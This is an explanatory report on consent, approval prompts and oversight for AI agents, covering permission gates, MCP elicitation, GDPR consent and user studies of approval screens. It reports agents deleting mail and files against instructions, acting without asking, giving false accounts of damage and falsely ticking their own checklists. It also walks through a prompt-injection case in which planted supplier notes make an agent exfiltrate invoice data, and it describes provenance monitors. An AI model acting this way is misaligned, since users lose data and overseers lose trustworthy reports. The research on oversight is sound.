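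The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it is real, and calls it strange that she never sent the single word "stop", which another user said would have ended the run. However, a small test showed the same weakness with no reported compaction. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) gave Claude Code a file of written preferences that told it to ask before making certain changes to a program. A second model classified four of the changes Claude Code then made as requiring a question. Claude Code asked about two and made the other two without asking, although the file mentioned changes of exactly that kind. The test was a single run on two short tasks, and it left out Claude Code's own permission prompts, which appear regardless of what the file contains.

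In Classmethod's example, by contrast, the developer instructed the agent to complete tasks without asking for confirmation, but had also attached an approval step to the agent's tools. The software still asked for approval before deleting the file.

Yan draws the same distinction from Yue's case and describes a proxy that could enforce it, a program that sits between the agent and a tool provider and forwards each call, blocks it or sends it to the user. If the proxy has classified the tool correctly, an agent that has lost the instruction to ask still can't delete mail without approval.

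Yue called the episode a rookie mistake, and perhaps she could have set up a gate of this kind. That affects how much she is to blame for her loss, but she still did not consent, because she had refused in advance exactly what the agent did. Her trouble in stopping the agent was a separate failure, since approval before an action doesn't help once the action is running. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, likewise lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing the risks of agents.

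### Two tiers in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built two forms of approval into Bedrock Agents, its service for developers who make agents. In the simpler form, user confirmation, the developer's application receives the function the agent would call and the values it would use. As AWS describes it, the application can then show these to the user, who can only confirm or deny the call.

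The other form is return of control. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains that Bedrock sends the details of the call and a unique identifier back to the application, which can make the call itself. The user can therefore do more than answer yes or no, and AWS News' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) notes that the user can change the values and add context before the action runs. Its example is an agent that handles requests for paid leave.

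Suppose such an agent proposes to book leave from Monday to Friday, but the employee wants to work on Friday. With user confirmation, she has to refuse, explain and wait for another proposal. With return of control, the application can show her a form where she corrects the date and submits it. Because she has written part of the action, her answer is an instruction as well as a permission, and she can less easily say later that she didn't know the dates. But if every field is already filled in, a user may submit the form as quickly as she would click through a yes/no prompt.

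With return of control, the application makes the call instead of Bedrock, so the developer also has to make sure that the values it sends are the ones the user saw. AWS has since renamed the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers, though existing customers can still use it. AWS directs new customers to a newer product, AgentCore (AWS's *Use action groups to define actions for your agent to perform*).

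### When asking is worth the interruption

Companies that offer approval steps also advise developers when to use them. Agno suggests confirmation for sensitive operations, calls that modify data, and actions with significant consequences. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends it as protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document so that the model will treat it as an instruction. Agno's advice is mostly about how much harm an action could do, while AWS's is about how likely the action is to be wrong. Neither considers whether the user would notice that an action is wrong.

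A simple rule combines all of these. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, d the chance that the user catches it when asked, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c every time, and wrong actions still get through with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − d). Asking is cheaper when

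p × L × d > c.

As an invented example, suppose one action in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), a wrong action takes 100 minutes to repair, and each prompt takes the user 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. Without asking, the expected loss is one minute per action. A user who catches 90% of wrong actions saves an average of 0.9 minutes per prompt, so asking is worthwhile. A user who catches 14% saves 0.14 minutes, which is less time than the prompt takes. The break-even catch rate is 25% (d = 0.25). Whether the same agent should ask about the same action can therefore depend on how attentive the user is.

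Asking can still be worthwhile when users are inattentive. At d = 0.14, it would save time on average if a mistake would lose the user more than about 179 minutes. A clearer prompt might raise d, or the developer could reduce L, for instance by having the agent move files to a recycle bin. If recovering them takes two minutes, the expected loss is 0.02 minutes, and even a user who caught every error would lose time by answering.

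The idea behind the rule predates language models. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Eric Horvitz that used expected utility to decide when software should offer a service. However, the rule is far from a complete guide to what agents should do.

The calculation leaves out mistaken refusals. If the user rejects 2% of correct actions and each rejection wastes ten minutes, this adds about 0.2 minutes to the average loss per prompt. The calculation also treats d as fixed, although a user who has answered forty prompts may be reading less carefully than she was at the start. Finally, it measures all losses in one unit, regardless of who bears them. When the agent deletes a colleague's drawings, the employee saves the 15 seconds, but the colleague loses drawings that may be impossible to replace in any amount of time.

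The rule's most serious omission is the user's right to decide. Under the rule, a question serves only to catch errors, so the agent would never ask if p were zero. Suppose an agent could predict perfectly which of two job applicants the employee would turn down. It still shouldn't send the rejection letter without her authority, because predicting her choice correctly is not the same as her making it. A low d doesn't remove her right to decide either. She may be bad at spotting faulty commands, but she is still entitled to refuse to have her files deleted. A developer can therefore use the rule to decide where an extra check is worth the trouble, but not where consent is unnecessary.

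### Placing checks in a long task

The rule applies to one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Zhou and colleagues treat this timing as a scheduling problem. Seven of the eight people in their first study were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the task without the agent.

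When participants found a wrong result, they usually went back to the beginning and looked through the steps until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built their model on this pattern. Each step has some chance of success, and once a step fails, everything after it counts as wrong. Suppose the user has verified step i and the next check comes after step j. If the times per step are constant, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

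T(i, j) = t_confirm + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)].

P is the chance that all steps from i + 1 to j succeed, and Q(m) is the chance that the first error comes at step m. The sum covers every step where that error could be. V(k) is the shortest expected time remaining once the user has verified step k. The first term is the time the check takes, the second covers the case where all the checked steps succeeded, and the bracket is the total time to find the error, explain it, redo the work and continue. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

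In their worked example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, inspection or repeated step takes one unit of time. A user who has verified the first step should check again after the second, third and final steps.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the scheduled checks and with one check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from about 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and tasks with late errors took 4.5% more.

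These savings probably overstate what users would gain in practice. Every trial the researchers compared contained a planted error, but at the success rates they assumed, about a third of the tasks would have finished without one. In a task without errors, extra checks can only add time. More accurate agents would shrink the gain further, and many current agents are more accurate than the researchers assumed.

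The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result sees that it is wrong, which amounts to setting d at 1. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model counts only lost time, so it treats a deleted file as the seconds it takes to redo a step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

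### Learning from earlier answers

A schedule like this needs estimates of how reliable each step is and how long the user takes to check it. An agent can instead decide when to ask based on the user's earlier answers. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted questions at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their coding agent, Hedwig, tries to learn such preferences from what a developer approves and refuses.

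Hedwig keeps firm limits apart from softer preferences. If a developer forbids changes to a certain folder, the software enforces this itself. Preferences about style or initiative go into the model's prompt when they seem relevant. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it touches security, how confident the language model is and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but were flagged for later inspection. Hedwig stopped to ask only when an action scored below 0.20, and it then adjusted the scoring based on the developer's answer.

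The evaluation used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and no real users. On 11 changes to a small program, Hedwig asked the cautious developer 6 questions, including all 4 that the second model rated necessary. It asked the permissive developer 4 questions, none of which the second model rated necessary. Claude Code, with the permissive developer's preferences written in its file, asked her none. Hedwig had already learned from 20 simulated decisions and Claude Code from none, so the comparison shows at most that the mechanism responds to a developer's history.

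After 15 simulated decisions, it had learned to count risky kinds of change more in favour of automatic approval for the cautious developer and less for the permissive one, the opposite of what one would expect. With so little data, the individual weights may not mean much. For both developers, though, the language model's confidence in its own proposal came to count more towards letting the action run, so an agent that is confidently wrong would be less likely to ask.

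Hedwig also treats each approval as evidence about what the developer wants. An approval given without reading makes the next question less likely, just as a considered one does. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against this because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A developer who has clicked yes all afternoon to get rid of the prompts would teach Hedwig to stop asking, and might then take its silence as a sign that nothing needs her attention. Hedwig does let her inspect what it has inferred and revoke her trust for one area of the code without losing the rest, so she can withdraw permission if she realises that her clicks have granted it.

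## Requests for personal data, credentials and preferences

When an agent asks for data rather than permission to act, the user's answer is something that the agent and other companies can keep and reuse. Suppose the employee asks her agent to book a flight to a customer's plant for herself and a colleague. The agent has a tool from a booking service, but it doesn't know the names in their passports, her date of birth or where she likes to sit.

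### From a missing detail to a form

The agent can get these details through elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), from the edition of 28 July 2026, describes an exchange between a server, the program through which the booking service offers its tool, and a client, the part of the harness that communicates with it:

1. The model calls the booking tool, and the client passes the call to the server.
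2. The server finds that details are missing. It sends back a message explaining why it needs them and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields to fill in.
3. The client turns the schema into a form and shows it to the user.
4. The user submits the form, declines, or closes it without choosing.
5. The client repeats the original call with her answer attached, and the server continues.

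For this flight, a shortened schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "full_name": { "type": "string", "title": "Name as in your passport" },
    "birth_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date", "title": "Date of birth" },
    "seat": { "type": "string", "title": "Seat",
              "enum": ["Aisle", "Window", "Any"], "default": "Any" },
    "colleague_name": { "type": "string", "title": "Second traveller's name" },
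    "keep_and_share": { "type": "boolean", "default": true,
                        "title": "Keep my details and send me partner offers" }
  },
  "required": ["full_name", "birth_date"]
}
```

The protocol allows only fields for text, numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a list. A server can't request a list of travellers with several details each, so this form has a separate field for the colleague. Clients that support default values should fill them in beforehand, so the employee would find the last box already ticked.

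The client reports her answer as "accept", "decline" or, if she closed the form without choosing, "cancel". Neither a decline nor a cancel gives the server permission, but only a decline expresses her choice. The protocol suggests that a server offer alternatives after a decline and ask again later after a cancel. If the server couldn't distinguish the two, it would either repeat a request she had refused or give up on the booking because she had closed a window by accident.

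In the Agent Client Protocol's version of elicitation, the agent asks the user for input through the client. A client that can't display a form should return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" are meant for the user's own choices. The Model Context Protocol is less strict and counts a browser that fails to load as a cancel. The Agent Client Protocol also requires agents to treat any answer they don't recognise as a cancel, so that they don't mistake it for agreement.

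Neither protocol forbids asking again after a decline. The first two editions of the Model Context Protocol's rules on elicitation recommended that clients limit how often requests appear, but the July 2026 edition dropped that recommendation.

### Passwords, keys and payment details

The June 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol forbade servers from requesting sensitive information through elicitation, but did not define "sensitive". This left tools that need a password or a payment with no approved way to get one. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, warned that developers would resort to insecure practices, such as asking for access keys in an ordinary form. Whatever a user types into a form passes through the client, which may log it or add it to the model's input. Taking payments this way would also require the client to meet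 the card industry's security standard, which Barbettini and Dawson wanted to avoid.

They proposed the web-address mode that the November 2025 edition adopted. The client must show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it where neither the client nor the model can see what the user types. The booking service can then receive the user's card details directly and store them for later calls.

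The November edition of the Model Context Protocol defined sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. Servers may still use forms to ask for names and email addresses, provided the user can review the request and decline. The July 2026 edition keeps this rule.

The definition covers passwords well but leaves out much of what people consider private. A passport number doesn't open an account or authorise a payment, so a developer may apparently request it in a form. The same goes for whether a passenger needs a wheelchair, or a meal choice that reveals her religion. Under the June wording, a cautious developer would probably have avoided all three.

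Agent Client Protocol's *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced on 24 July that the protocol's version of elicitation was complete. This version is based on the July edition of the Model Context Protocol but is stricter when a client can't open web addresses. The agent must not use a form to collect a secret instead. It must find another safe way or let the operation fail.

Both protocols use "must" for duties that developers have to fulfil to comply and "should" for duties that allow exceptions. The dated columns in the table refer to editions of the Model Context Protocol.

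| Duty | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep passwords and keys out of forms | Must | Must | Must | Must |
| Show who is asking | Should | Must | Must | Must |
| Offer clear ways to decline and cancel | Should | Must | Must | Must |
| Let the user review and change a form before sending it | Should | Must | Must | Must |
| Show the full web address and get consent before opening it | No such mode | Must | Must | Must |
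| Make clear what the request is for | Should | Should | Should | Should |
| Limit how often requests appear | Should | Should | No rule | No rule |

Under the Model Context Protocol, most of the user's protections are now mandatory, but making the purpose of a request clear is still only recommended, even though consent depends on it. The server must send a message explaining why it needs the interaction, but a client can show that message in small grey type without breaking any mandatory rule.

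Even a genuine web address can lead to something the user hasn't agreed to. The Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which Alice starts a login on her own account with an honest service and tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob logs in willingly, believing that he is connecting his own account, but the service attaches his access to Alice's. Servers must therefore check that the same person starts and completes the login.

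### What a filled-in form leaves out

By pressing "Submit", the employee shows that she was willing to send these values. For that to be consent to what happens to them next, she needs to know several other things:

- **Purpose.** Her date of birth serves one purpose on a ticket and another in an advertising profile. If she was told only about the ticket, she agreed only to that.
- **Recipient.** The client must show which server is asking, but the booking service may pass her details on to an airline, a payment company or an advertiser.
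- **Retention.** Lending someone a fact for one trip is different from adding it to a permanent file.
- **A way to proceed without it.** If she can't leave a field empty and still get her flight, her only choice is whether to travel.

An elicitation request has no dedicated field for who will receive the data or how long they will keep it. Developers can include this information in the message, but the protocol does not require it.

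European law is more demanding. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes. The person must signify agreement to the processing of their personal data "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, quotes this definition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

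Under Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), whoever relies on consent to process personal data must be able to demonstrate that it was given. A request for consent inside a longer declaration must be clearly distinguishable from the rest. People may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and must be told of this right before they consent. Withdrawing doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must consider whether a company made its service depend on consent to processing that the service didn't need.

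The booking form does badly on these tests, although its first two fields are acceptable. Consent and performing a contract are two of the six legal grounds for processing personal data. The service can use the employee's name on the contract ground because it needs the name to issue her ticket. Calling this consent would suggest that she could refuse and still fly. The seat preference is also harmless, since she can leave it at "Any".

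The service needs consent for what the last box covers, but the box doesn't obtain it properly. It is already ticked, so leaving it alone is not a clear affirmative action. It also combines two purposes, keeping her details and sending her offers, and she may want to agree to only one. According to the consultancy Aphaia, the minimum information the EDPB requires includes the identity of the data controller and the purpose of each processing operation. The box doesn't name the partners, and nothing tells her how to withdraw consent later. Two empty boxes with the partners named, a retention period and a link for withdrawing consent would come much closer to what the law requires.

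If the service also refused to book the flight unless she ticked the box, her consent would not be freely given, because booking a flight doesn't require partner offers. The EDPB gives the similar example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users turn on location tracking and accept its use for advertising. Their consent isn't freely given either, since editing photos requires neither.

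The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer, and accepts their consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. If the engineering firm wanted its agent to collect the employee's travel history for the firm's own records, a form with a clear "Decline" button probably wouldn't make her consent valid. The firm would need another legal ground to collect the data.

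These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. The privacy group noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), says the new text would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding "legitimate interest" in processing personal data, so they would generally not need consent. Noyb also objects that the text narrows the definition of personal data, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the definition would stay as it is. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. If the change became law, the booking service might be allowed to reuse the employee's details without asking, but that would not mean she had agreed.

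### Data given for one step and used in the next

An agent that has received an employee's date of birth to book a flight may still have it when it books a hotel, joins a loyalty programme or fills in a form for a customer's security desk. Asking her again each time would be tedious, but reusing it without telling her could be wrong, even though she gave it willingly.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She argues that each social setting has norms about what people may reveal and where that information may then go, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. In her view, information therefore isn't simply private or public. For example, a patient may tell her doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist, but the doctor would violate her privacy by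 telling her employer.

Later versions of the theory describe a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. When the agent copies the date of birth from the flight booking to the loyalty programme, the person and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes. The terms change too, because she supplied the date to get a ticket, not to receive offers. Each tool the agent uses is a different recipient, though the agent may look like a single recipient that already has her date of birth.

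Consent has a smaller role in this theory than in the GDPR's definition. It is one of the terms on which information may pass, along with others such as confidentiality or legal duty. A flow of information can therefore be acceptable even if nobody was asked about it. For example, an airline crew may learn a passenger's seat without her permission.

Critics can object that the theory favours whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, but she allows a new practice to override them if it better serves the setting's purposes and wider values. Agents raise a harder problem because many of their data flows have no settled norm. For example, people don't yet agree on whether an assistant that booked last month's flight should remember the passport number. The agent then has good reason to ask, and it should name the new recipient and purpose: "Use the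 date of birth from your flight booking to join the hotel's loyalty programme?"

### How people decide what an agent may share

People seem to treat the same information differently depending on where it goes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States and kept the answers of 203. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. In five questions they chose the tools or data the assistant would need for a request, and in twenty more they decided whether it could share particular data. Five of those twenty included data the task did not need. For each item, participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

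On average, participants chose "always" for 56% of items in entertainment but 22% in finance. Their answers also varied within travel, where they chose "always" for 44% of requests involving a calendar, 33% involving a booking tool and 18% involving cloud storage, from which the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. They still agreed to about three quarters of the cloud storage requests at least for that occasion. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, likewise reports that people approved a type of data, such as location, for one app and purpose but not for another.

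"Yes, but ask me next time" was the most common answer for the booking tool, at 45%. These participants wanted the flight booked but hadn't agreed to later uses. Participants who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always" less often than the whole group (20% against 36%) but also chose "never" less often (4% against 11%), apparently because their concern made them want to decide case by case.

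Participants were not especially good at deciding which data to share, at least by the researchers' standard. At least once, 97% of them approved sharing data that a task didn't need. They agreed to share such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. These figures suggest that a clear statement of purpose is important but won't prevent all oversharing.

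The researchers asked about privacy at the start and warned participants that tools might collect too much, which should have made them more careful than usual. But participants weren't risking a real passport, which probably made them less careful. The researchers also counted withholding data that a task required as "under-permissioning", which measures whether the task could go ahead, not whether the person chose badly. Wu and colleagues themselves interpret many of these refusals as deliberate.

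Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these choices, so that an assistant could answer in the user's place. It combined a language model, given the person's earlier decisions, with a method based on similar people's decisions. It predicted 85.1% of choices correctly, but it would have shared about 15% of the data that people had refused to share. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests.

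Accuracy was 66.9% without any of a person's earlier decisions. Approving everything would have been slightly more accurate, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data (69%) were approvals. Adding the person's earlier decisions on one to four queries raised accuracy to 77.7%.

The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", and these made up more than half of all answers on average. The model therefore predicts which standing rule people would choose when they want one. If someone wants to be asked each time, even an accurate prediction of "yes" would override that request. Wu and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to the user and letting her revoke earlier permissions, but a user who wants to decide each time would also need a way to stop the model from answering for her when it is confident.

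### Data about other people

The booking form also has a field for the colleague's name, and a real form would have fields for his date of birth and perhaps his passport number. The employee cannot consent on his behalf here, just as she could not consent to the loss of his drawings. The GDPR's definition of consent supports this, because it describes a person's agreement to the processing of data "relating to him or her".

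If the colleague has asked her to book his seat, she can pass on the details the ticket requires. His request doesn't cover the box for partner offers, since he may not know it exists. The schema makes it easy to consent for him by mistake, because it puts both travellers' details above a single box that refers to "my details". A better form would limit the box to the person filling it in and send the colleague a separate request. Article 14 of the GDPR also normally requires a company that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the person concerned, so the booking service normally still has duties to him after the employee submits the form.

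Parents face a version of this problem when they book for their children, although they usually have authority to decide. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that users could sometimes give an invented name instead, which may work for a personalised bedtime story but not for an airline ticket.

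A form shows the user whose details she is handing over. If she instead lets the agent search a shared folder for her passport scan to make a travel booking, it may also open her colleague's scan without showing her that it has. Contextual integrity, which judges a use of data by the terms on which the data was shared, is more useful here than the user's consent. The colleague gave the firm a copy of his passport for business travel, so using it for a trip he has agreed to take fits those terms, but keeping it in the agent's memory for later tasks doesn't. The harness could limit the search to the user's own documents, or delete whatever the booking did not need.

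## What the user is shown and can judge

A permission prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave the user unable to judge it. The command may not show which files it will change, and a step that looks harmless may complete something she forbade earlier. Consent depends on understanding, so it matters how much she can learn from the screen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) holds that a human "in the loop" is not a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence, or gets it after the action has taken effect.

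### Commands and their effects

The command "cargo build" assembles a program written in the language Rust, and a programmer who sees it in a prompt will recognise it as routine. But the build also runs scripts from third-party code that the project depends on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of these scripts reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and changes her shell settings. She can't learn any of this from the prompt, even though it is accurate.

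Short commands can also mislead a reader who knows what each word means. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. To catch the mistake in a prompt, a user would have had to notice the missing quotation marks.

Conversely, a complicated command can have a trivial effect. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The pump designer could easily have judged "change one word in this file", but not the script. Codex also offered the option to approve the script and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. That approval would also have covered later edits to other files.

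Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents damaged, lost or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports cover 13 products, and most are bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets everything run. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. A few reports belong to both groups.

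In most of the 105 cases, the user had stopped looking at prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that this happens partly because the prompts are uninformative and partly because there are so many of them. If they are right, the figure of 31 understates the problem. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, though, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. A language model also did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed. Faults in the harness contributed to 218 reports and faults in the model to 168, so users were not the most common cause.

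Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for a better prompt. In the reports that record how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, shows the user a command's effects instead of the command itself. It lets the command run but holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts it. If a malicious build changed the user's shell settings, she would see that change. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it opens a file that contains secrets, and names the file in the question. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents that could inspect the effects detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the task, so the user would have to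 spot them in the final review.

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

Holding changes back works for files on the user's own computer, but not for an email that the agent has already sent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor.

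The user has allowed the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A prompt listing the tool, recipient and file name would be accurate, and even a careful user would have no reason to refuse. But approving it would send out the data she had said must not leave. By O'Neill's argument, she would have consented to sending the auditor a report, but not to sending him that data.

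Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. They call a violation local if it is visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. A user who is shown the exact recipient and file name can spot a forbidden payment but can't tell where "report.csv" came from.

Software can trace that origin if it records where each file comes from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs the calls an agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of its work. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies the rule

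L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the recorded ancestry of z. A new file thus inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, so "report.csv" stays connected to the raw rows whatever the agent calls it. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the likely effect and compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns "unknown" if its record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

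The approval screen built on this monitor, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact action about to run. Above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't display the verdict, so she has to decide for herself whether the action breaks her rule.

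One weakness of that wording is that a proper file of totals is also "built from raw invoice rows", since the agent has to add them up. Hossain and colleagues say that the monitor checks how a file was derived, not only what it was derived from. The user needs to see the same distinction. She would learn much more from "contains copies of 212 invoice rows" than from "built from", which might lead her to refuse a file that complies with her instructions.

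### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler screens. They recruited 80 people through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Every participant reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some came at the end of a dozen steps.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. Another screen added the exact arguments. The chronological log also showed the user's restriction and every earlier event. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked them into a statement of consequences. In the table, workload is the score on a standard questionnaire, with higher scores meaning more demanding work.

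| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People reviewing requests with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The effect of switching from the log to the ledger, which changed only how the facts were arranged, is much less certain. After adjusting for the type and length of the task and other differences, the researchers estimated that the switch cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference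 with 95% probability under their model, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it includes the possibility of no effect.

The evidence that the ledger is faster is slightly stronger. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. Both screens still took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt and were considerably more demanding.

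The ledger also did not help equally with every kind of request. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. These groups are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed to explain a long chain of files. This is a problem because users most need help with long chains.

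Unsafe requests are rarer in real use than in the study. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people decide at the rates in the table. With the ledger, users would stop about 3 more unsafe actions than with the conventional prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take around 17 seconds longer on a typical prompt. That could be well worth it for payments but far too much for renaming files. The rates would probably change too, since people who rarely see a violation may stop looking for one.

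The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the two fuller screens. Neither of the simpler screens displayed the user's restriction, and participants were reviewing tasks they had not set. A real user would have written the restriction herself and may remember it without help, at least in a short task.

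The study also used correct statements of consequences, which a working system would have to produce by itself. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When part of the record was missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. A user who relies on the ledger would see no warning about the violations the monitor missed, and might trust the screen more because it had warned her before.

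### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a better display can create misplaced trust. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Much of the first study, and all of the second and third, concerned checking an agent's finished work instead of approving its next action. But a user answering a prompt also has to judge the agent from a record of what it has done.

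In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained two.

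The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these percentages are only a rough guide. People who missed an error often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying for approvals of whole plans, where the user may have only a reasonable-looking list of steps to judge.

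In the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the agent's full record and compared this display with the original. Participants who identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

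With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise. The interval for the time saved is consistent with no effect, and the interval for false confidence only just excludes it. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues plausibly suggest that these ticks may have made people surer than they should have been.

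In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This may be because the ledger draws on recorded events instead of the agent's account. But its users never saw a wrong statement, so nobody knows yet whether they would open the linked events and find the mistake. Hossain and colleagues say that a future study should include wrong statements.

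### What practitioners say they read

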